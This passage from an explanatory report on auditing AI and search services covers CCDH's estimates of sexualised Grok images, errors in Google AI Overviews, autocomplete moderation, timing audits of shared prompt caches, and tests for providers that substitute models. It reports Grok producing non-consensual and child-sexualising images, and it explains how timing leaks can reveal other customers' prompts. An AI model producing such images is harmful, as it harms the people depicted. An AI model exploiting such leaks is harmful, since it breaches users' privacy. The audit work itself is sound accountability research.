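Fontana and colleagues could examine the request, the original photograph and the result. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, rejecting about four in ten. Swimwear is easier to recognise than a non-consensual request, so the early counts probably contain fewer false flags, but a model's unchecked total still warrants some caution. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person pictured. Excluding those cases lowers the rate from 3.05 to 2.94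 per cent.

Neither X nor xAI answered the *Times*'s request for comment. An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" from Grok's account. That account publishes the chatbot's replies, so the admission is poor evidence of what the company had found.

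X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it announced technical limits on editing real people into revealing clothes. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The fall is too large to be chance, but the scrape can't show how much of it came from better filters and how much from having fewer or different users. The scrape also covered only X, and Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, which no scrape of public posts would find.

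### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH's best-known estimate is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind it. CCDH sampled 20,000 images, of which 12,995, or 64.975 per cent, were sexualised. It multiplied that share by the total number of images, about 4.62 million, and got 3,002,712.

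For a simple random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on a share is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share and n is the sample size. Here p is 0.64975 and n is 20,000, which gives 0.0066, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. Multiplied by 4.62 million, that is roughly 31,000 images. So chance in drawing the sample could plausibly have moved the estimate to anywhere between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

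The estimate for children is much less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and the same multiplication gives 23,338, give or take about 4,500. Classification errors also matter more when counting rare images. A model that wrongly flagged one image in 400 would produce 50 false cases in a sample of 20,000. That would hardly affect a count of 12,995, but it would be about half of a count of 101, so a person needs to check each flagged image.

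These margins are valid only if the sample was random, the total was right and the classifications were correct. If the total were off by 5 per cent, the estimate of three million would change by 150,000, nearly five times its margin. The definition matters even more. Conger and colleagues used a different sample, counted only women and estimated 1.8 million.

Posts can also disappear before anyone collects them. By 15 January, only 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 of their 51,477 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all 1,436 had met their definition, the rate would have been 5.8 per cent instead of 3.

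All these figures count the images Grok posted, not the people who saw them, so an image with a million viewers counts the same as one with none.

### Checking AI-written search answers

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written answers that appear above the search results, with links to sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested whether those sources support the answers. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers' program ran 55,393 searches from Google's public lists of trending queries, each in a fresh browser with no history. Google returned an Overview for 13.7 per cent of all the searches and 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.

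A language model split the Overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent lacked support: 7.0 per cent that no cited page mentioned, 2.7 per cent that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4 per cent on which the cited pages conflicted. In one contradiction, an Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described a flyby.

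Two people then checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each of its five categories, and agreed with 98. But one of the 20 verdicts of "clear" support was wrong, and 85 per cent of all claims had received that verdict. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25 per cent. If some of the claims wrongly rated "clear" were unsupported, the 11 per cent figure is too low.

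Other problems could make the rate too high. The program didn't collect social media pages, so it couldn't check claims that relied on them. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them. Weather forecasts could also raise the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program copied them.

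An unsupported claim may still be true, so researchers measuring accuracy need something else to compare the answers with. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded medical Overviews against criteria written by physicians. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared Overviews for searches about baby care and pregnancy with the "featured snippet", another highlighted answer on the same results page. The two were inconsistent in 33 per cent of cases, though the comparison alone can't show which answer is wrong.

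At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made up of questions with known answers. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that the Overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October and 91 per cent in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. In February, though, 56 per cent of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Oumi headlined its own account with the finding that 50 per cent of Overviews were "untrustworthy", a much higher figure than the 9 per cent error rate in February.

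Google replied that SimpleQA itself contained mistakes and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The second objection is fair, and it also applies to trending queries, which may differ from the real mix of searches that only Google knows. Sports made up 51 per cent of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran and health only 0.5 per cent, so their figures for health rest on 74 Overviews.

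Oumi nevertheless concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9 per cent error rate would give 51 million wrong answers. But this calculation assumes that every search returns an Overview. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 13.7 per cent of searches, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million. Even that estimate assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches, such as those about last night's basketball, as they are on SimpleQA.

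## What do autocomplete suggestions reveal?

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query as someone types it into a search box. Operators rarely publish what their users search for, so these suggestions are one of the few public signs of it. An auditor can easily record the suggestions that appear, but operators also remove some, so it is much harder to tell whether a missing phrase is blocked or just rarely searched for.

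### What goes into a suggestion

Google says on its help page that it starts with common past searches that match what the user has typed. It also considers the user's language, location and search history, and any recent surge of interest in a topic. In a 2020 explainer, Google compares suggestions for "driving test" in California and Ontario, which name different places and spell "centre" differently. After a basketball team wins a big game, a search about that game may appear even if searches about the team are more common.

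Google then filters the list. Automated systems block suggestions they classify as violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and employees remove others that break the company's rules. For example, suggestions may not support or oppose a politician or attach disparaging terms to a named person. Google admits that it is especially cautious with names and may block harmless suggestions.

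Autocomplete can also create some of the popularity it measures. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because searches for her name produced suggestions related to "escort". Haak and Schaer (2022) describe in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* how the publicity led more people to search for and click on those phrases. Some companies deliberately distort popularity by paying online workers to search for chosen terms so that an unflattering suggestion drops down the list, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*.

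Google says people shouldn't compare autocomplete with Google Trends, a public tool that charts interest in search terms, because autocomplete doesn't simply list the most common queries. That is a good reason not to use Trends to predict the order of suggestions. But if Trends showed heavy interest in a phrase for months while autocomplete suggested only rarer ones, popularity alone could not explain the difference.

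### Half a question, many groups

To audit autocomplete, researchers write a fixed list of partial queries and record the suggestions for each. They then repeat the list with one element changed, such as the name, social group, place or date, and compare the results.

Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, combined question words with identity terms, as in "why do black" and "should jews", and collected Google's suggestions. They gathered 2,690 questions about 12 social groups and sorted them by the quality each question mentioned. For example, "why do gay" produced "men have high voices" and "men lisp", according to *Don't be Evil?*, Cision's press release about the study. The questions about male, black and gay people contained the most negative stereotypes.

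These results show what Google displayed at the time. They are weaker evidence of what its users believed, because someone may type a stereotype while doubting it or after hearing it from someone else. The study also didn't measure any effect on readers. Baker explains in *In the press* that the paper does not argue that people automatically absorb the stereotypes they read in a search box.

Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, studied which stereotypes Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo suppress. The engines heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and nationalities, but moderated those about age and gender less. Google and DuckDuckGo were strict overall, and Yahoo was more permissive. In examples from Leidinger's slides, the most permissive engine completed "why are Jews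 so" with "cheap" and "rich", while even the stricter ones offered "sensitive" and "controlling" for women and "shallow" for men.

Comparing engines helps separate moderation from popularity. If a query gets plenty of suggestions on Yahoo and none on Google, lack of interest probably isn't the reason, unless the two have very different users. Comparison doesn't help when no engine gives suggestions. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) reports about 2,000 stereotypes concerning 274 social groups, collected from the same three engines, but none about LGBTQ+ people. Baker and Potts had found many stereotyping questions about gay people on Google in 2013, so their later absence probably reflects moderation.

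Results like these can go out of date quickly. In the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos describes trying hundreds of queries about sex and violence to find the limits of the two engines' filters. Google told him that a committee met periodically to review complaints and propose changes. He warned in Slate (2013) that, with hundreds of updates a year, the algorithm might have changed before anyone read his article.

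### Following the suggestions further

A search box usually shows ten suggestions at most. Robertson and colleagues (2019) got past this limit by entering each suggestion as a new query, recording the suggestions it produced, and repeating the process with those. They called the method recursive algorithm interrogation and used it to map networks of suggestions on Google and Bing. Google's suggestions were more numerous and varied than Bing's. They also released *suggests*, a software package for such audits.

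Haak and Schaer applied the method to the names of 55 German politicians. They entered each name alone and then with each letter from a to z after it, which could yield 270 suggestions per name instead of ten. They followed the suggestions down to eight levels and collected 21,407 suggestions from Google over two days in February 2022.

Long chains of suggestions can drift away from the person. "Volker Wissing", a minister's name, led to "wissing", which is also the name of a town, so Haak and Schaer removed that suggestion and all those that followed from it. They dropped the former minister Gerd Müller because most suggestions concerned a footballer with the same name. Software then sorted the remaining suggestions into politics, places and personal life.

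Women's names produced a larger share of political suggestions than men's. Earlier studies, which looked only at the first ten suggestions, had found the opposite. Haak and Schaer think deeper levels of suggestions may differ from the top level, though they also included multi-word phrases, which the earlier studies had left out.

The result could also be luck. It only just passed the usual 5% threshold, and Haak and Schaer tested gender, age, party and office against several outcomes, so a few results would probably pass by chance. They also count a suggestion eight levels down the same as one at the top, although far fewer users will see it.

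Haak later took part in a larger audit of search suggestions about American politicians. Many slanted suggestions are only implicitly hostile, which makes them hard to score one at a time. Haak and Kreutz (2024), in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, had a language model compare suggestions in pairs. They used the results to rank the suggestions with Elo, the system that rates chess players by whom they beat.

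In *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*, Bruns (2025) reports that Haak used pairwise comparison on about 47,000 suggestions for 352 politicians. Google offered a somewhat larger number of biased suggestions than Bing, but Bing's were more strongly biased on average. Biased suggestions appeared more often for Republicans and younger politicians. This doesn't show that either company disfavours Republicans, since the pattern could come from what people type about them.

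### Sexual suggestions on children's accounts

Auditors need less data to find out whether a safety setting ever fails. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness created TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the UK. According to KVIA, there were seven accounts, all on factory-reset phones with no search history. Some used "restricted mode", which TikTok says limits exposure to sexually suggestive content.

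According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, the accounts still received sexually explicit search suggestions, which led to pornography. The phones had no search history, so the suggestions could not have been based on the user's earlier searches. Seven accounts are enough to show that the protections failed, but far too few to estimate how often real children see such suggestions. TikTok said it acted immediately once it learned of the problem.

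The test also can't show where the suggestions came from. TikTok places ready-made search queries on videos as well as in the search box, and users can't switch them off. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) notes a lack of empirical research on how the company generates them.

### Did Google protect Hillary Clinton?

On 9 June 2016 the YouTube channel SourceFed accused Google of altering its suggestions to help Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. For "hillary clinton cri", Google suggested "crime reform" and "crisis" but not "crimes", which Bing and Yahoo did suggest. A few days earlier, Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search* had reported that typing "lying" into Google produced "Lying Ted", Donald Trump's nickname for his rival Ted Cruz, but typing "crooked" did not produce "Crooked Hillary".

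Google (2016) replied that its algorithm avoids completing any person's name with offensive or disparaging terms, which would explain the missing "crimes". As for the nicknames, it pointed out that neither "Lying Ted Cruz" nor "Crooked Hillary Clinton" produced any suggestions. A filter that matches full names might well fail to block "Lying Ted", but that doesn't explain why "Crooked Hillary" was missing.

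Comparing Google's suggestions with Bing's and Yahoo's showed that they differed, but could not show that Google favoured Clinton. Testing that required trying other names, as Graves (2016) did for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton's problems?* She entered "cri" after the names of Casey Anthony and George Zimmerman, both acquitted of murder, and got no suggestions. She also got none for "Donald Trump fraud" or "Bernie Sanders arrest".

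These results are consistent with a general filter, but "Donald Trump rac" brought up arguably offensive suggestions. An imperfect filter would produce exceptions like this, but so would a filter that protected Clinton more carefully than Trump. Graves rated the accusation "Mostly False", which seems right, but half a dozen searches can't rule out some unequal treatment.

A larger test could have detected a partisan difference in filtering. Suppose an auditor entered the same accusations after the names of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and Google's autocomplete omitted them for 45 of the Democrats but only 30 of the Republicans. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand such tests. The auditor would still have to check that people searched for the accusations about equally often for both parties, because a phrase that nobody searches for won't appear in the suggestions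 even without a filter.

Google has since said that its policy on names began in 2016, so the filter was at most a few months old when the video appeared. Dated records of suggestions from before and after the change would also show whether the accusations disappeared for every candidate at once.

### Did Google hide the attempt on Donald Trump's life?

A gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. Two weeks later, Google users noticed that typing "attempted assassination of tr" brought up Harry Truman but not Trump. Typing "president donald" brought up "president donald duck" and "president donald regan", according to ABC News' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024). In a letter to Google's chief executive, Republican senator Marshall (2024) called the missing assassination suggestions "willful discrimination".

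Google gave a different explanation for each gap. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice-president, told Marshall that the company blocked suggestions about hypothetical political violence against current figures, but not historical ones such as Truman. Isakowitz said the system was out of date, so it still treated the attack on Trump as hypothetical after it happened, and attributed the "president donald" problem to a bug that also affected former presidents of both parties. Cercone and Swann (2024), also writing for PolitiFact, list two of Google's examples. Typing "President ba" brought up "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama, and typing "vice president k" brought up nothing, although Kamala Harris was by then running against Trump.

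Both a general filter and a deliberate attempt to hurt Trump would remove suggestions about the shooting, so their absence does little to show which explanation is right. The Obama and Harris examples are more useful, because a general fault would produce them and a plan to hurt Trump probably would not. The conservative outlet Blaze Media reported in *Big Tech appears to censor Trump assassination attempt* that Bing also failed to offer relevant suggestions. The outlet suspected both companies of censorship, but they could easily have had similar rules about violence.

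However, the Obama and Harris examples came from Google itself, and nobody could repeat the searches after it fixed the bug. Independent records from before 13 July would be better evidence. If Google's account is right, they would show no assassination suggestions for Joe Biden either. Auditors could also have checked the suggestions for Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, who survived a shooting in May 2024. An out-of-date filter of the kind Google described should have hidden suggestions about that attack too.

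Even if the filter treated everyone alike, Google's motive would still be unclear. In a second letter, Marshall argued that Google had no justifiable reason not to update its system after such a prominent event. Google began releasing improvements on 29 July, 16 days after the shooting. Thorsten Joachims, a Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that search companies don't typically update such models every day because of the cost and technical risk. An innocent delay is therefore plausible, but only Google's internal records could show when its staff noticed the gap and why they didn't fix it sooner.

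The same difficulty arises when a chatbot fails to give an answer. In October 2026, users in the United States found that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, did not answer when asked who won the 2020 presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests by reporters who connected through other countries. AI Mode answered normally in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. For a reporter in Britain, it named Biden until she switched to an American connection. The system could produce the answer, so something specific to American users was probably blocking it. Google called the problem a technical gap, which outsiders cannot check.

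## What can response times reveal about an AI service?

The time a model takes to answer depends partly on how much work its computers do, so outsiders can learn something about that work by timing the answers.

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then writes its answer one word fragment, or token, at a time. The first stage affects the time to first token, the delay before any text appears. The second determines how fast the rest arrives. Longer prompts lengthen the first stage, and larger models are usually slower at both. An operator can also speed up responses, for example by reusing work stored from an earlier request.

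Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, divide the first delay into three parts:

time to first token = network and routing time + queueing time + execution time

A user sees only the total response time, which combines the model's processing time with any delays before it. According to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), a request that waits behind others takes a long time even if the model then processes it quickly. A single response time therefore reveals little, so auditors compare many.

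### The prompt caching audit

Many requests to an AI model begin with the same text. A shop's chatbot, for example, might send the same ten pages of instructions before every customer's question. Prompt caching stores the model's intermediate calculations for that opening and reuses them when another request starts the same way. According to OpenAI's documentation, the opening must match exactly and, on its recent models, be at least 1,024 tokens long. Reuse makes the answer start sooner, and OpenAI charges up to 95 per cent less for the reused tokens.

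*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the time saved by caching to find out which companies cached prompts and whether their customers shared a cache. The method compares response times for new prompts, for which the operator can have nothing stored, with those for prompts whose opening the researchers have already sent. If responses to the second group are faster, the operator is probably caching. If they are faster even when the earlier prompts came from a different account, the accounts probably share a cache.

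A statistical test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. In a follow-up study, *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of responses in each set that had arrived by each point in time and takes the largest gap. With 250 responses in each set, a gap of about 12 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% false alarm rate. Fahey adopted Gu and colleagues' much stricter rate of one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 28 points.

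At a 5% false-positive rate, a test of 17 services would probably produce at least one false alarm even if none of them cached anything. A strict threshold reduces only the false alarms caused by chance. If the auditor sent all the new prompts at a busy hour and all the repeated ones at a quiet hour, the test would detect the difference in traffic. Fahey alternated the two kinds of request so that a busy spell would slow both.

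Gu and colleagues found that seven companies, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their customers. According to Sun and Xiao, they tested 17 APIs in total.

Gu and colleagues also found evidence that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which helps software find similar documents. In a decoder-only model, the calculations for each token don't depend on later tokens, so stored results for the opening of a text can be reused whatever follows. In the main alternative, the calculations also depend on later tokens, so a new ending would make the stored results useless. A speed-up for texts that share only their opening is therefore evidence of a decoder-only design.

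### Why a shared cache is a privacy problem

When customers share a cache, an unexpectedly fast reply can reveal that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This can matter even if the text is public, because it shows that someone is using it and when. Related leaks through timing and network traffic can expose parts of other people's conversations.

The answers don't show whether the model reused stored work or whose request that work came from, so customers have to rely on what the operator tells them. OpenAI's announcement of prompt caching states that "Prompt caches are not shared between organizations", yet the audit found sharing in an OpenAI embedding model. The announcement may not have covered that model, but customers could not have learned that from the quoted sentence.

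Sun and Xiao write that companies restricted each cache to a single account after the audit, though Fahey says only that most did. OpenAI's current documentation and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* say caches are not shared between organizations. Google Cloud says caches for the Claude models it offers are unique to each customer's project.

These limits don't protect people who share an account without knowing it. OpenRouter gives its users access to many companies' models through one interface. By default it forwards their requests under its own credentials, so the company running the model sees them all as one customer. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested this with his own accounts and prompts made of random letters. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept his accounts separate when he used their services directly.

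When two accounts sent requests through OpenRouter, Groq's usage data showed that one had reused the other's stored work in 100 per cent of cases. At Fireworks, the timing test gave strong evidence of sharing. At OpenAI, the usage data showed reuse in only 4.8 per cent of requests, far below the 50 per cent Fahey had set as his criterion for detection. Even that low rate suggests sharing, though, because two accounts would hardly send the same thousands of random letters by coincidence. The sharing disappeared when Fahey had OpenRouter use separate credentials from each company for each account.

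Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged his message and asked to see his code. He invited its staff to the repository and heard nothing more.

Sun and Xiao propose a fix that lets all customers share a cache but delays each fast reply until it would have been ready without the stored work. They score an observer's ability to detect reuse from 0, for guessing, to 1, for certainty. In their tests, the fix lowered the score from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, with little loss of capacity. It would also defeat an audit like Gu and colleagues'. The system reports usage and charges customers as if it had reused nothing, so an outsider could not detect reuse from the bill either. Customers would again have to rely on the operator to tell them whether they share a cache.

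### What noise can hide

Fahey's results also show that timing tests can easily miss caching. In eight of his 18 test set-ups, the companies' usage data clearly showed that the model had reused stored work, but the timing test detected a difference in only two of those eight. In one of the two, at Groq, the replies that reused stored work were slower on average than the others (0.77 seconds against 0.46), so something other than the time saved by caching must have affected the response times.

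The strict threshold is part of the reason, since a lower false alarm rate also means less power. But a looser one would have produced a false alarm. When Fahey used Groq directly from two accounts, the times differed enough to pass a 5% threshold, although the usage data showed no sharing.

The effects can be tiny compared with ordinary delays. Fahey's evidence of sharing at Fireworks through OpenRouter rests on an average difference of 0.04 seconds. In a test of a shared server, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that the last request in a burst waited an average of 17.5 seconds for its first token under heavy load and 2.4 seconds under light load. Heavy load added 48 seconds to the total time for an answer that involved reasoning.

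Network distance adds a delay unrelated to the model, so Fahey sent every request from the same data centre region. Batching, in which a machine processes several customers' requests together, makes each request's time depend partly on the others. Routing also affects response times because the stored work sits on particular machines, and OpenAI warns that heavy traffic may send a request to a machine without it. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the company isn't caching. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times varied less on machines reserved for one customer than on a shared service, but reserved machines cost more and may not behave like the service most people use.

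Some signals are still large enough to detect despite the noise. Sun and Xiao sent very long and very short prompts to Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini. From the delay, they could tell which kind they had sent almost every time at Anthropic and Gemini, and about nine times in ten at OpenAI. When they tried to infer this from the delay of a separate short request sent just afterwards, they did no better than guessing. Users can therefore learn something from the timing of their own requests even when they can't detect anyone else's.

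### Estimating a model's size and design

A model uses many of its weights, also called parameters, to write each token, so larger models tend to write more slowly and cost more to run. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not disclosed. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo wrote at most about 55 a second at $30 per million. Erdil compared these figures with estimates of how fast and cheaply GPT-4 could run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters.

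Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the range is 100 to 400 billion parameters. The estimate depends on which chips OpenAI used and how much profit it made, and outsiders can't infer either from speed. An operator can also speed up a large model by spreading it over more chips.

The research group Epoch AI relied on how delay grows with the length of the prompt, which depends less on a model's overall speed. In a standard design, called full attention, the model relates each token to every earlier one. Doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work. Newer designs avoid much of it, so their delay grows more nearly in proportion to length. Epoch AI fitted this curve to each model's times to first token:

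delay = α + βx + γx²

The formula α + βx + γx² describes the delay in seconds for a prompt of x million tokens. α is a fixed delay, β measures growth in proportion to length, and γ measures how much the curve bends upwards. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, γ was about 8.0 (95 per cent interval 6.8 to 9.1). The γx² term accounts for 5.8 seconds of a delay of about 11.2 seconds at 850,000 tokens, but only 0.02 seconds at 50,000 tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, γ was about −0.2 (interval −1.2 to 1.3), which is consistent with no bend.

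To guard against noise, Epoch AI sent long and short prompts one at a time in random order, and checked the result with two other statistical models that allow for queueing delays. It also began every prompt to a given model with the same cached text. At 100,000 tokens, this cut the typical variation in Sonnet's delay from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds, perhaps because the shared text kept the requests on the same machines.

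The results are good evidence that Terra and Sonnet process long prompts differently, but weaker evidence of why, because an operator could also bend the curve by sending its longest prompts to different machines. Epoch AI groups Claude Opus 5 with Sonnet in its main text, but calls the Opus result inconclusive in an appendix. The appendix is right, because the interval for Opus runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes both zero and Terra's value.

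Response times can't establish which model is answering. In Epoch AI's measurements, GPT-6 Sol's response times closely follow those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so an auditor with only timing data would struggle to tell them apart. GPT-6.1 Sol is slower than GPT-6 Sol for short prompts and faster for long ones, but a change of hardware or serving software might produce the same difference. Researchers who want to identify a model usually study its wording instead.

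### Timing as a check on operators

Most research on the timing of AI services treats it as a security leak, and little of it uses timing to hold operators to account. Epoch AI's study, which began with a difference in pricing, comes close. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the two Claude models in the study. The study's timing curves suggest that long prompts may cost OpenAI more to process, but they can't show whether doubling the price is fair.

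Public speed trackers simply measure how fast companies deliver their models. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes taking the median of each test run and averaging the medians over five days. This reduces the influence of a few slow replies, but it would also dilute a one-day slowdown. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host the same openly available models. It reports how often each company was slow but not the threshold for "slow", so other researchers can't reproduce those rates.

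Many companies charge for reasoning tokens that they don't show to the customer. Response times are poor evidence of how many of these tokens a model wrote, because the delay depends on the service's load as well as the length of the output. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a way to detect inflated token counts using cryptographic records instead of timing. A trusted third party receives records derived from the hidden tokens, and in the paper's experiments the method detected inflation up to 94.7 per cent of the time. An outsider doesn't have these records without the operator's cooperation.

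## How can outsiders tell which model is answering?

Customers who pay for a particular AI model usually get back only text, which doesn't prove which model wrote it. The company running the service can therefore serve a different model, or an altered version of the one it advertises, which is called model substitution. The savings can be large. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, recorded prices in March 2026 that ranged from $0.05 to $5 per million input tokens. A reseller that charged for the most expensive of those models and served the cheapest would save 99 per cent of its input costs.

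A company can also save money by serving an altered version of the model it advertises. Quantization, for example, stores the model's numbers at lower precision, and a model stored at 4 bits per number needs about a quarter of the memory it needs at 16 bits. Other changes are accidental, such as an incorrect setting. Few customers can avoid the problem by running the model themselves, because the largest models need too much hardware.

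A single odd answer is no evidence of substitution, because language models pick their words partly at random. If the genuine model gives a strange answer once in a hundred requests, a customer who sends 500 requests a day will see about five strange answers a day even if no model has been substituted. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much either, since a quantized copy or a smaller model from the same family may give the same name. Auditors therefore compare many answers.

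### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. They studied Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model. An auditor can therefore collect one sample of answers from a trusted copy and another from the suspect endpoint, using the same prompts and settings.

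The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues lined up two answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which they had the same token or character. They then calculated a distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 24, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint at 15. The distance is 20 + 24 − (2 × 15), or 14. If the same model had written both sets, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

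To find out how often chance would produce a distance of 14, the auditor can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and measure the distance again. If only three of a thousand such shuffles give a distance of 14 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and watermarked ones (whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern marking it as machine-written), at a 5% false alarm rate. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It nearly always detected swaps between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between Llama models of different sizes or generations.

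*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to AI agents' choices between tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, rather than to their wording. Two choices count as similar only if the agent picked the same option in the same kind of task.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

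These results are unlikely to be false alarms. Gao and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1 per cent, so 31 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. They also accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and failed an endpoint only if the test rejected it in at least five of ten repetitions.

A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave less varied answers than the trusted copy. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, in all three published samples, while the trusted copy's answers varied. A different model might do that, but so might the same model at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Gao and colleagues requested the same temperature everywhere but couldn't check whether each company applied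 it.

The size of the difference is also informative. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine one as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and that is a different model. But a large distance doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy, partly because two models can both be wrong in different ways.

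Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect their models' answers (in its case, quantization). Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they shared nothing with the company before publication.

### One answer per prompt

A test that sends the same prompt ten times is easy to recognise. A dishonest company could send the repeated prompts to the genuine model and other users' prompts to a cheaper one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations.

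For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a trusted copy of the genuine model. The auditor scores each answer by how predictable its words are under the genuine model, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts it should be in the top tenth about a tenth of the time. Ranks that bunch together are evidence of a different model.

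Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power over every level of substitution, from none of the answers to all of them. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the earlier test. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, which is no better than chance because the false alarm rate was also 5 per cent.

The ranking is also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on a service run by Hugging Face, the earlier test reported a difference every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so almost none of them matched. With the space restored, the earlier test reported a difference only 21 per cent of the time.

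### Why a little substitution is hard to find

A company can save money by using a cheaper model for only some answers. If it replaces every answer, the switch is fairly easy to detect. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some question half the time and the cheaper model does so 20 per cent of the time. An auditor who asks 25 times expects 12.5 yeses from the genuine model and 5 from the cheaper one. Chance typically moves the genuine model's count by about 2.5, so the gap of 7.5 is three times the usual variation.

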